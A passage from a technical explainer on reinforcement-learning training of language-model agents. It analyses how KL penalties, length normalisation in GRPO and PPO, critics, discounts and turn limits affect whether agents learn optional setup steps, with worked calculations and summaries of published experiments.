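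A direct test would give agents an optional preparation step with a known benefit and train them at several discount factors. In the running example, agents that maximize the objective should switch from the setup to the direct route when γ falls below about 0.992 per turn. If the trained agents also skipped the setup at 0.995, where it still has the higher expected return, the cause would be the difficulty of learning the setup.

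## Adding the cost of staying close to a reference model

A discount or a fixed per-token penalty treats every token alike, but many training runs also include a penalty that depends on which tokens the model writes. Developers save a copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning, and reduce the reward when the trained policy's probabilities differ from those of this *reference model*. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is meant to stop the policy from drifting away from ordinary language, exploiting flaws in the reward or forgetting what it already knew.

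### The penalty token by token

Let s be the text so far and a a possible next token. The *KL divergence* at that point is

KL(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · ln( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) )

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities and averages it over the tokens the policy might write. Because it uses natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If training has multiplied a token's probability by e, about 2.72, the token contributes 1 nat each time the policy writes it.

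Suppose the reference model starts a turn by running the tests 20 per cent of the time and the trained policy does so 40 per cent of the time. Running the tests contributes ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and doing anything else contributes ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 nats. The average is 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.10 nats. A single token's contribution can be negative, but the average is never below zero, and it is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

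The probability of a whole attempt, τ, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

ln( π(τ) / π_ref(τ) ) = Σ_t ln( π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) )

Tool outputs drop out of this sum, because the environment's reply to a given command has the same probability whichever model wrote the command. At γ = 1 every term has the same weight, so the token penalties add up, on average, to the KL divergence between the two models' whole trajectories. Training then maximises

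E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the weight of the penalty.

A longer attempt has more terms in the sum, but a term is zero on average wherever the policy and the reference agree. A thousand extra tokens add nothing to the average penalty if the reference would have written them with the same probabilities. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses the same property in a proof about reasoning, where the penalty grows in proportion to length if the policy deviates at a constant fraction of positions.

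### The best policy under the penalty

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the policy that maximises this objective. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one trajectory to another can't raise the objective, so the slope with respect to π(τ) must be the same for every trajectory. That slope is

R(τ) − β·( ln( π(τ) / π_ref(τ) ) + 1 )

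Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(τ) gives

π*(τ) = π_ref(τ) · exp(R(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two trajectories A and B, therefore,

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp( (R_A − R_B)/β )

If both earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the best policy keeps the reference's odds between them. Length doesn't appear in the formula. If the reference solves a task in 10 turns twice as often as in 30, the best policy does too. An undiscounted reward alone leaves the two solutions tied, and the penalty breaks the tie in favour of whichever one the reference produces more often, even if that is the longer one.

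If the environment is partly random, a policy can't choose whole trajectories. Brown and colleagues give the equivalent rule for single actions, in which the best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp((Q − V)/β). Q is the expected return after the action, including later penalties, and V is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The same mathematics gives the penalty when a policy learns to always show a behaviour that the reference shows in a fraction q of its attempts. If the policy otherwise keeps the reference's odds, each attempt with the behaviour becomes 1/q times as probable as under the reference, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q) and the penalty is β·ln(1/q). The setup routine in an earlier example, where an untrained policy picked the right action half the time at each of 10 turns, has q = 1/1,024. Performing it every time gives a KL divergence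 of 6.9 nats, so the penalty is 0.28 at β = 0.04 and 0.007 at β = 0.001.

The penalty therefore depends on how unlikely a behaviour is under the reference model, and only indirectly on time. A policy that returns to the reference model's behaviour incurs no penalty, however long that behaviour takes. Unlike a penalty for each token generated, this penalty can't make giving up better than trying unless the reference model tends to give up.

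### Twelve turns of setup under the penalty

In the running example, the penalty cancels the 0.06 gain from setup when setup adds 0.06/β nats. At β = 0.001 that is 60 nats, or 0.01 nats for each of the 6,000 extra tokens. At β = 0.04 it is 1.5 nats, or 0.00025 nats per token. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value in training with verifiable rewards, and uses β = 1 as a stress test that pulls the model strongly towards its starting point.

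The formula for the best policy also gives how often that policy would choose the setup. The last three columns below show this for reference models that do the setup in half, a tenth, and one in 1,024 of their attempts.

| β | Nats that cancel the gain | Reference: 1 in 2 | Reference: 1 in 10 | Reference: 1 in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.04 | 1.5 | 82% | 33% | 0.4% |
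| 0.01 | 6 | 99.8% | 98% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 60 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.04, the policy takes the same 12 turns, with the same benefit, either routinely or rarely, depending on how often the reference model took them.

These figures assume that success depends only on luck once the agent has chosen a route. If success depends instead on what the model writes later, the policy can also learn to write the successful versions of both routes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which studies image models, states that for a reward of 0 or 1, the best policy's log-odds of success are the reference's log-odds plus 1/β. At β = 0.04 this multiplies the odds by e^25, so both routes would succeed almost every time. The odds of choosing setup would then rise by a factor of only 1.10, the ratio of the original success rates. Real networks may fall well short of this ideal.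 *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the ideal policy, a small β tends to make it settle on a narrow set of successful outputs.

Whether 60 nats is a lot depends on how the policy has changed. A 6,000-token attempt reaches 60 nats if training has multiplied the probabilities of 60 tokens by e and left the other 5,940 unchanged. Picking the best of several attempts by the reference model produces very little divergence. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* cites an upper bound of ln N − (N−1)/N for the best of N, which is 1.8 nats for N = 16. Over a 16,000-token attempt, that is about 0.0001 nats per token.

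The objective also limits the divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can't score better than the reference under the penalised objective if its divergence from the reference exceeds 1/β nats. At β = 0.04 the limit is 25 nats, or an average of 0.0016 per token over 16,000 tokens, so a policy that averaged 0.01 would score worse than the reference. At β = 0.001 the limit is about 0.06 per token, and 0.01 is well within it.

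These limits give a rough sense of the cost's size, but the cost in a particular run has to be measured. Someone with both models can sample setup turns from the trained policy, compute each token's log-probability under the two models and add up the differences. An average over whole responses could be misleading, since the changes may be concentrated in a few places. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) cites earlier research that found reinforcement learning acts on a few tokens where derivations branch.

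The penalty acts like a per-turn time penalty when a setup routine is both long and unusual. If an agent builds a search tool in a style the reference model rarely uses, and each token adds 0.01 nats of divergence, a 500-token turn adds 5 nats. The penalty is then 0.005 per turn at β = 0.001 and 0.20 per turn at β = 0.04. If the agent instead spends 12 turns listing and reading files, as the reference model often does, the penalty may be close to zero.

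### Raising the penalty to shorten answers

An early experiment used the penalty to control length. In *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the problem was that training on human preferences made answers much longer, largely because the reward models favoured long answers. The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of task: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversation (RLCD). One of their remedies was to triple β from 0.04 to 0.12, in the hope that a policy closer to the reference would also stay closer to its length. The average lengths in tokens were:

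| Task | Reference model | β = 0.04 | β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 |

The heavier penalty removed most of the extra length on WebGPT, hardly any on Stack and none on RLCD. It also lowered the reward on all three tasks, and simulated judges preferred the heavier-penalty answers to the standard ones only 43 to 45 per cent of the time. Even larger values of β hindered training. A true length penalty would have shortened the RLCD answers unless some other pressure outweighed it. A penalty on unfamiliar text needn't shorten them, because a policy can write longer answers in language that is likely under the reference model.

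Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, with a target of 156 tokens, the policy averaged 118 tokens with the KL penalty and 167 without it. On RLCD, with a target of 120, it averaged 98 with the penalty and 163 without it. The penalty evidently kept both policies closer to their reference models, which wrote shorter outputs. On Stack, where the reference model already averaged 203 tokens and the target was 250, the penalty made little difference (252 with it and 248 without).

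### Long passages and brief decisions

The penalty may fall very unevenly within a single attempt. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an attempt into rounds. In each round the model writes a passage of reasoning with a candidate answer, then decides whether to stop or try again. This division is only a way of analysing the model's output, since the model is still a single network that predicts the next token.

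A passage of L tokens contributes L terms to the KL sum, and the decision contributes one. If every term is about δ, the penalty is about Lδ for the passage and δ for the decision, a ratio of 500 to 1 for a 500-token passage. The reward doesn't have this imbalance, since the passage and the decision receive the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty keeps the passages close to the reference while leaving training relatively free to change the decisions.

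This matters for slow behaviour because the choice to continue or stop determines how long an attempt lasts. Suppose the reference would submit its work after any given extra turn with probability 0.1. Continuing through all 12 turns of setup then adds 12 × ln(1/0.9), or 1.3 nats. Even at β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.05, slightly less than the gain from setup. If the reference would submit with probability 0.5 instead, continuing through the same 12 turns adds 8.3 nats, and the penalty is 0.33.

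The argument is weaker than the ratio of 500 to 1 suggests, because the terms needn't be the same size. A passage of 500 familiar tokens at 0.001 nats each adds 0.5 nats, whereas a single decision to continue adds 2.3 nats if training raises its probability from 0.1 to 1. The theorem also includes later penalties in the value of each decision. An agent that tries again has to write another passage, so a large penalty on passages also lowers the value of continuing, even though the immediate penalty on the decision is small.

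Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to multiply four- and five-digit numbers, then tested it on other sizes. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning was right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for one trained on worked examples that included corrections. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the figures were 34 and 0 per cent. On hard problems, the reinforcement-learning model still rejected roughly 40 to 60 per cent of its wrong answers, while the other model rejected almost none. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning improves the decision to try again. It provides little evidence about the KL penalty, because the experiment compared two kinds of training and didn't vary β.

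### Placing the penalty in the reward or the loss

Zhao and colleagues assume that the penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO-based training on human preferences, and say that GRPO works the same way. Shah and colleagues say that GRPO instead adds the penalty to the *loss*, the quantity the update minimises directly, which changes what the penalty does.

A penalty in the reward becomes part of the return, so choosing to begin a setup routine is penalised for every unfamiliar token that follows. A penalty in the loss instead pulls each token's probability back towards the reference separately. Penalising the 60 nats in the example this way would lower the probabilities of the unfamiliar tokens but not the return from choosing setup. The break-even calculation above therefore applies only to a penalty in the reward.

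The formula for estimating the divergence also matters. K1 is the plain log-ratio, ln(π/π_ref), for the token the policy wrote. K3 is r − 1 − ln r, where r = π_ref/π, which is less noisy and never negative. Both give the right divergence on average, but Shah and colleagues found that only one of the four combinations gives the right update for a penalty on the whole response:

| Estimate | Place | Average effect on the update | Training |
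|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
| K1 | loss | none | sometimes unstable |
| K3 | reward | distorted | collapses |
| K3 | loss | a different penalty on each token | stable |

With K1 in the loss, the KL term applies no penalty on average and only adds noise, even when β is large.

GRPO commonly uses K3 in the loss. According to Shah and colleagues, this has the same average effect as a *forward* KL penalty on each token, which averages the log-ratio over the tokens the reference would write instead of those the policy writes. A forward penalty mainly penalizes the policy for abandoning what the reference does, and only lightly for adding something new. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty, which gives option i probability β·π_ref(i)/(c − R_i), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded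 options again keep the odds relative to each other that they had under the reference.

The two penalties give very different results when options have unequal rewards. Suppose a single token commits the agent to setup, and the reference picks that token once in 1,024 attempts. At β = 0.04, the best policy under the forward penalty picks it about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent under the ordinary penalty. Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward produced more accurate models than K3 in the loss, and recommend it, so developers who follow their advice will penalise unfamiliar setup more heavily at the same β.

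### How many recent recipes keep the penalty

A table in Shan Yang's paper lists the training recipes of 20 released reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Eleven have no KL penalty and eight have one, and two of those eight also reset the reference model during training. The table doesn't give the algorithm for the remaining model. Several of the models share a recipe. Counting each family once, six families omit the penalty and seven keep it, so the penalty isn't obsolete. All 20 models trained mainly on mathematics, so they are weak evidence about agents, though the AppWorld experiments with turn limits described earlier also had no reference penalty.

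Research runs from 2026 follow the same trend. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets β to 0 on the grounds that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses the DAPO recipe without a reference penalty. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), training with β = 0.04 delayed collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method. Its developers attribute the lower accuracy to the policy staying too close to the base model. Shah and colleagues found that a lower β gave higher accuracy when training on fresh attempts. But when the attempts came from older versions of the policy, as often happens in large runs, a small penalty of β = 0.005 helped keep training stable.

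Without the penalty, the objective subtracts nothing for an unfamiliar routine, so setup is worth 0.06 however rarely the reference would have done it. The objective also does nothing to preserve the reference's odds between equally rewarded routes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected return itself drives a policy towards a few of the rewarded outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. Suppose a policy succeeds by the direct route in 60 per cent of attempts, succeeds with setup in 30 per cent and fails in the rest. If training adjusts a separate score for each of these outcomes, the push on each success's score is its probability times the failure rate, which is 0.06 for the direct route and 0.03 for setup. The direct route therefore extends its lead, although both successes earn the same reward.

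Unfamiliar behaviour is harder to learn with or without a KL penalty. Shan Yang counted the problems that a trained model could solve after its starting model had failed in all eight attempts, and subtracted the reverse cases. The net gain added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Most of the models had trained without a KL penalty, so they must have stayed close to the starting model largely because of what they happened to sample.

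### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, as in the discounted training of Ayoub and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports the reason given in ProRL, a method for long training runs: after a few hundred steps, the divergence from a fixed reference grows to dominate the objective and training stalls. Resetting the reference returns the divergence to zero, so the policy is no longer penalized for changes it has already made.

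Repeatedly resetting the reference model can weaken even a heavy penalty. If each stage reaches its best policy under the ordinary penalty, it multiplies the odds of choosing setup by exp(0.06/β), which is 4.5 at β = 0.04. A setup routine that the original model performed once in 1,024 attempts would reach 0.4 per cent after one stage, 28 per cent after four and 64 per cent after five. Five stages at β = 0.04 end with the same policy as one stage at β = 0.008. Estimating the penalty on unfamiliar setup from a run's settings therefore requires knowing both β and how often the reference changed.

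## Checking the update rule for hidden preferences about length

A training run with γ = 1, no length penalty and no reference model can still push a policy towards shorter or longer attempts. The push comes from the code that turns rewards into updates, and it is easy to miss because the written objective contains no term for length.

### Dividing by the length of the response

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Its usual form averages over the tokens in each attempt and then over attempts, so a token's weight in the update is the advantage divided by the attempt's length.

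Suppose a group contains two correct and two wrong attempts, and each pair has one attempt of 10,000 tokens and one of 16,000. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for correct attempts and −1 for wrong ones. The last two columns give the push on each token, in ten-thousandths.

| Attempt | Advantage | Divided by own length | Divided by a fixed 16,000 |
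|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 10,000 tokens | +1 | +1.000 | +0.625 |
| Correct, 16,000 tokens | +1 | +0.625 | +0.625 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1 | −1.000 | −0.625 |
| Wrong, 16,000 tokens | −1 | −0.625 | −0.625 |

Because GRPO divides by response length, each token in the short success gets 1.6 times the reinforcement of a token in the long one, and each token in the long failure gets a smaller penalty than a token in the short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the policy learns to favor shorter responses when they are correct and longer ones when they are wrong.

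The update favours shorter or longer attempts only when the text so far indicates how the attempt will turn out. In the example, the success and the failure at each length cancel, so the update doesn't change how often the policy chooses either length. But if an agent has a correct answer after 10,000 tokens, the update favours submitting it over 6,000 more tokens of checking, and if the attempt is hopeless, it favours carrying on.

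Dividing by length can also change which route training favours. On average, a route's push per token is its success rate minus the group's mean reward, divided by its length. The standard deviation is the same for both routes, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In the running example, setup gets the larger push only if the group mean is above 0.5. If the policy uses only the direct and setup routes, the mean is at least 0.60 and setup is still favoured. Early in training, however, half the attempts might take neither route and fail. If the rest are split evenly between the two routes, the mean is about 0.32, and the direct route gets about a third more push per token than setup, although it succeeds less often.

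### The proposed correction and the dispute over it

Liu and colleagues propose dividing each response's loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the response's length. They also drop the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

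The comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began rising more slowly, while Dr. GRPO restrained the growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on five benchmarks. Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. But it suggests that some of the lengthening in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described earlier, may have come from the update rule and not from better reasoning.

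In 2025, Liu and colleagues found the same division outside GRPO, in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including those in TRL, OpenRLHF and verl, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that developers carried it over from pre-training code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Later papers differ on how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it minor in GRPO because contributions from correct and wrong answers roughly balance within each update. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that compares the old and new probabilities of whole responses and excludes many more tokens from the update.

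Responses don't always get longer, either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses under ordinary GRPO shrank almost to nothing, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that GRPO wrote shorter responses than DAPO, which weights every token in a group equally by dividing by the group's total token count. The longer responses weren't necessarily more accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones in a small Qwen model trained with GRPO's averaging. The length bias would produce this pattern, but so would differences in difficulty, if harder problems take more tokens and the model gets them wrong more often.

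*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to list the objects in crowded images, describes a case closer to optional setup. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, and GRPO's division by length amplified the push to list fewer objects. The developers used Dr. GRPO's constant divisor to avoid this. An agent whose short attempts succeed first could face the same pressure to skip preparation.

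*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's correction reduces bias but makes updates noisier. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) also objects to weighting every token equally, because if wrong answers are longer than correct ones, they contribute more of the update. That can disrupt training, but it isn't a preference for length in the same sense, because the exact gradient of the undiscounted objective also sums over every token and so includes more terms for longer responses.

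*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends averaging within each response to remove the length bias, but Liu and colleagues identify that averaging as the source of the bias. Anyone checking a run should find the divisor in the code instead of relying on a label such as "unbiased".

### A late reward and a poor critic

In PPO, λ may also introduce a length preference, because it sets how much the update relies on the critic's predictions. In the running example, the first setup token comes about 16,000 tokens before the reward, so at λ = 0.95 the final outcome has effectively no direct influence on that token's update.

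An accurate critic makes up for this because its estimate of success rises during setup. If a poor critic predicts 0.60 throughout, the setup tokens get an advantage of about zero even in attempts that succeed because of them. The update then doesn't reinforce setup, even though γ = 1 and the objective favours it.

A critic can also create a preference for short responses. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and its outputs shrank sharply even though the reward did not depend on length. They had initialized the critic from a reward model, as is common. Reward models learn to score finished responses, so they tend to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predictions therefore rose as the text grew, and each rise increased the advantages of the tokens before it. Early tokens gained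 the most, which Yuan and colleagues identify as the cause of the shortening.

The shrinkage stopped when the researchers trained the critic on outputs from a fixed policy before starting reinforcement learning. They also set λ to 1 for the critic, so it learned directly from final outcomes, and kept λ at 0.95 for the policy. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6 per cent on AIME problems, and PPO with both changes scored 41.9 per cent. Without the separate λ values, the score was 29.4 per cent. That result closely matches the run with λ = 1 for the policy, so it may not isolate the benefit of changing λ for the critic.

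The unit of time matters for λ as it does for γ. With λ = 0.95 per turn instead of per token, the first of 32 turns would receive 20 per cent of the final signal directly. Ren and colleagues provide some support for measuring time in turns. In one search-agent run, a median of 89.5 per cent of the variation in the critic's predictions within an attempt was between turns rather than within them.

This problem mainly affects PPO runs that use λ = 0.95 with long outputs, which are a limited share of training runs. Yang and colleagues report that methods without a critic dominate current practice, and some PPO libraries default to λ = 1.

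### Why failures can lengthen responses

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that responses often grow during training because of how PPO computes its loss, and not because the problems require more reasoning. Their analysis assumes γ = 1, λ below 1 and a loss averaged over the response's T tokens. Let R be the difference between the final reward and the critic's last prediction. If the critic's earlier predictions change little from token to token, the average loss is roughly proportional to

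−R / (T(1 − λ))

After a failure, R is negative and the loss is positive, so a longer response has a lower loss. With λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token response. After a success, R is positive and a shorter response has a lower (more negative) loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long failures and short successes.

The loss alone doesn't show that the update favors longer responses, because the update treats the length of each sampled response as fixed and changes only the probabilities of its tokens. Comparing individual tokens explains the effect more clearly. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of an attempt that is going to fail. The token that ends the response gets a large negative advantage, because the failure follows immediately. A token that leads to several hundred more tokens gets almost none,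 because λ has reduced the weight of the failure by then. The update therefore makes continuing more likely, even without division by length. If the critic predicted the failure accurately, R would be zero and this effect would disappear.

In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on four olympiad problems and never solved any of them. Every attempt earned a reward of −0.5, so the objective favored no particular length. During training, responses grew longer and the loss fell. This fits the analysis, but the formula makes the loss depend on length, so the loss would have fallen as responses grew, whatever caused the growth.

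They also criticise Dr. GRPO's reasoning. They point out that when a response gets longer, GRPO's sum over tokens grows along with the divisor, so the average need not change. This is true of the loss as a whole, but the decision to stop or continue is a single token, and its weight still falls as the response gets longer. They then prove that penalising a failed response makes its final stop token less likely. But responses that continued past the same point and failed are also penalised, which makes continuing less likely. If stopping and continuing are equally unlikely to succeed and the divisor is constant, the two effects cancel on average. With GRPO's division, the penalty for stopping early is larger, so the policy shifts towards continuing.

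On four unsolvable problems, GRPO gave every attempt an advantage of zero, so only the KL penalty remained, and responses fell below 80 tokens. Failures can lengthen responses through GRPO's division by response length only when some attempts in the group succeed.

Training on problems that a model could sometimes solve shortened its responses instead. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model with PPO on eight mathematics problems, with no discount or length penalty. Its average response on the MATH500 test fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, while accuracy fell from 84.2 to 81.0 per cent. On the 2024 AIME, responses fell from 12,104 to 6,752 tokens and accuracy from 32.5 to 30.0 per cent. They chose training checkpoints partly for short responses, so these figures somewhat overstate the reduction, but they show that undiscounted training can make responses much shorter. Whether responses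 grow or shrink depends partly on how often the model solves its training problems.

### What longer behaviour costs to learn

Even if a developer fixes the divisor and the critic, longer behaviour can still be harder to learn. One reason is that a policy may rarely produce it. For example, an untrained policy completed the ten-turn setup once in 1,024 attempts. *VAPO* (2025), which describes a PPO-based method from ByteDance, notes that long reasoning also makes rewarded answers rarer, but doesn't measure by how much.

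GRPO partly compensates for a strategy's rarity when no other strategy works. Fatemi and colleagues show that if k of N attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((N − k)/k), so a lone success in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87. Optional setup doesn't get this boost if the direct route already works. If 10 of the 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.77, including the only one that used setup.

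A single outcome is also weak evidence about any one step. Detecting the full 0.06 benefit of setup takes about 130 attempts by each route, as calculated earlier. If each of the 12 setup turns contributed an equal 0.005, detecting one turn's contribution by the same standard would take about 19,000 attempts with that turn and 19,000 without it. A setup that works only when complete would give no separate signal for its individual turns.

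Reducing this noise can bring back the problems with λ. Fatemi and colleagues find that at λ = 1 the possible error in PPO's average loss grows in proportion to response length. Yuan and colleagues measured 41.9 per cent accuracy on AIME problems with λ = 0.99 for the policy and 29.4 per cent with λ = 1. Tool-using agents face additional noise from the environment. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that GRPO training often collapsed abruptly on a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, which they attribute partly to unstable advantage estimates.

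Longer attempts also use more computing. With a budget of 16 million tokens, a developer could sample 1,600 direct attempts and expect 960 successes, or 1,000 attempts with setup and expect 660. Direct attempts therefore provide about 45 per cent more successes to learn from, even though each is less likely to succeed. The extra computing doesn't lower a setup attempt's advantage within its group, but it reduces the number of updates the budget allows.

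At γ = 1, with no other length penalties, setup's 6,000 extra tokens subtract nothing from the 0.06 gain in the objective. The policy must still learn to use setup, first by producing it and then by gathering enough evidence that it helps. How hard this is depends largely on the starting model. If the model already prepares often, perhaps because it learned from examples that did, training doesn't have to discover the behaviour. A discount, by contrast, would keep lowering the return from setup even after the model had learned to do it routinely.

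## Summing the costs for a whole training run

Two costs can together change an agent's best route even when each is too small to change it alone. Anyone judging a training run therefore has to find all the costs and add them up to determine the cost of a slow step.

### The procedure

1. Name the step. Settings may count tokens, turns or longer segments, so convert them all to one unit. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which assigns credit to segments of a tool-using attempt, includes the conversion in its general formula: a segment of τ steps multiplies the value of what follows by γ^τ. (The paper itself sets γ to 1.)
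2. Read the discount from the run's settings or the library's default, and check that the algorithm uses it.
3. Find every limit. There may be separate limits on turns, tokens and elapsed time. For each one, find out whether a truncated attempt scores zero, scores below zero or drops out of the update.
4. Look for length penalties, including any that apply only during part of training.
5. Find β and the reference model, how often the developers replace that model, and whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss.
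6. Check the update rule for division by response length and, if there is a critic, for the value of λ. These settings don't change the expected return, so keep them out of the sum and treat them as part of the learning cost.
7. Compute the smallest gain in success that would justify k extra steps.

For the last step, write the expected return of the direct route as

J = p·(1 − c)·γ^n − u·c − ℓ − β·D

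Here p is the chance of success with unlimited time, c is the share of attempts that the limit truncates, and n is the number of steps. The penalty for a truncated attempt is u, which is 0 if the attempt just scores zero. The average length penalty is ℓ, and D is the divergence from the reference in nats, which counts only if the reward includes the KL penalty. If the update excludes truncated attempts, c is 0.

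With primes for the slower route, k extra steps are worthwhile when

p′ > (J + u·c′ + ℓ′ + β·D′) / ((1 − c′)·γ^(n+k))

The smallest worthwhile gain is the right-hand side minus p.

### Three configurations of the running example

As before, setup adds 12 turns to a 20-turn task and raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.66. A 60-turn limit again truncates 1 per cent of direct attempts and 8 per cent of attempts with setup.

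- Configuration A has γ = 1, and truncated attempts score zero.
- Configuration B has the same limit and scoring, with γ = 0.995 per turn.
- Configuration C has γ = 1 and leaves truncated attempts out of the update. It also has a KL penalty in the reward with β = 0.001, and setup adds 30 nats.

| Configuration | Direct | Setup | Setup's lead | Smallest worthwhile gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 × 0.99 = 0.594 | 0.660 × 0.92 = 0.607 | +0.013 | 0.046 |
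| B | 0.594 × 0.995^20 = 0.537 | 0.607 × 0.995^32 = 0.517 | −0.020 | 0.086 |
| C | 0.600 | 0.660 − 0.001 × 30 = 0.630 | +0.030 | 0.030 |

In configuration B, neither cost alone would reverse the choice. Setup stays ahead by 0.013 with only the limit and by 0.019 with only the discount. It needs a gain of 0.046 under the limit and 0.037 under the discount. Under both it needs 0.086 but provides only 0.06, so the choice reverses.

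These figures use average lengths and assume that truncated attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest. In configuration B, if truncated attempts would have succeeded only half as often as the average for their route, both routes would return 0.540. The attempts that finish within the limit are also shorter than average, especially on the setup route, and allowing for this would help setup a little more. The loss of 0.020 therefore applies to this simple model, and a real run with the same settings could show a gain or a loss.

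The sums also leave out the extra tries an agent needs to learn from a smaller difference between routes. In configuration A, an agent would have to try each route about 2,750 times before the difference of 0.013 was as large as its standard error, compared with about 130 times for the full difference of 0.06.

### A discount added to a turn limit in practice

Configurations A and B have a rough counterpart in a real experiment. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld with a 50-turn limit and no KL penalty, using γ = 1 in some runs and γ = 0.95 per turn in others. The agent earns 1 for completing the task and up to 0.5 over the attempt for the share of the task's tests it passes. A program reruns these tests after each turn, so the reward isn't purely terminal. The discount applies only to the part of the update that compares individual turns, and the comparison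 of whole attempts is undiscounted.

Ma and colleagues call the discount's effect a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, each extra turn takes 5 per cent off the credit that earlier turns get for later rewards. In groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90 per cent of cases. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, this share fell to between 5 and 16 per cent.

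With the discount, success on the standard test set fell from 71.5 to 68.5 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 78.2 to 68.2 for a 9-billion one and from 78.7 to 65.1 for a 35-billion one. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the discounted results for the largest model varied widely. The table gives the 9-billion model's results by difficulty, as a rough check against the objective. Its last two columns multiply each success rate by 0.95 once per turn.

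| Tasks | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 | Discounted value, γ = 1 | Discounted value, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% | 0.410 | 0.432 |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% | 0.261 | 0.257 |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% | 0.039 | 0.028 |

On easy tasks, the discounted policy traded some accuracy for speed and scored higher by this measure, as its objective would predict. On hard tasks it scored lower, so optimizing for discounted success can't by itself explain why it stopped so soon. Perhaps it learned to be brief on tasks where brevity helped, and this carried over to the hard ones. The check is only approximate, because the turn counts include failed attempts and the calculation ignores the rewards for partial progress.

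### Auditing a published recipe

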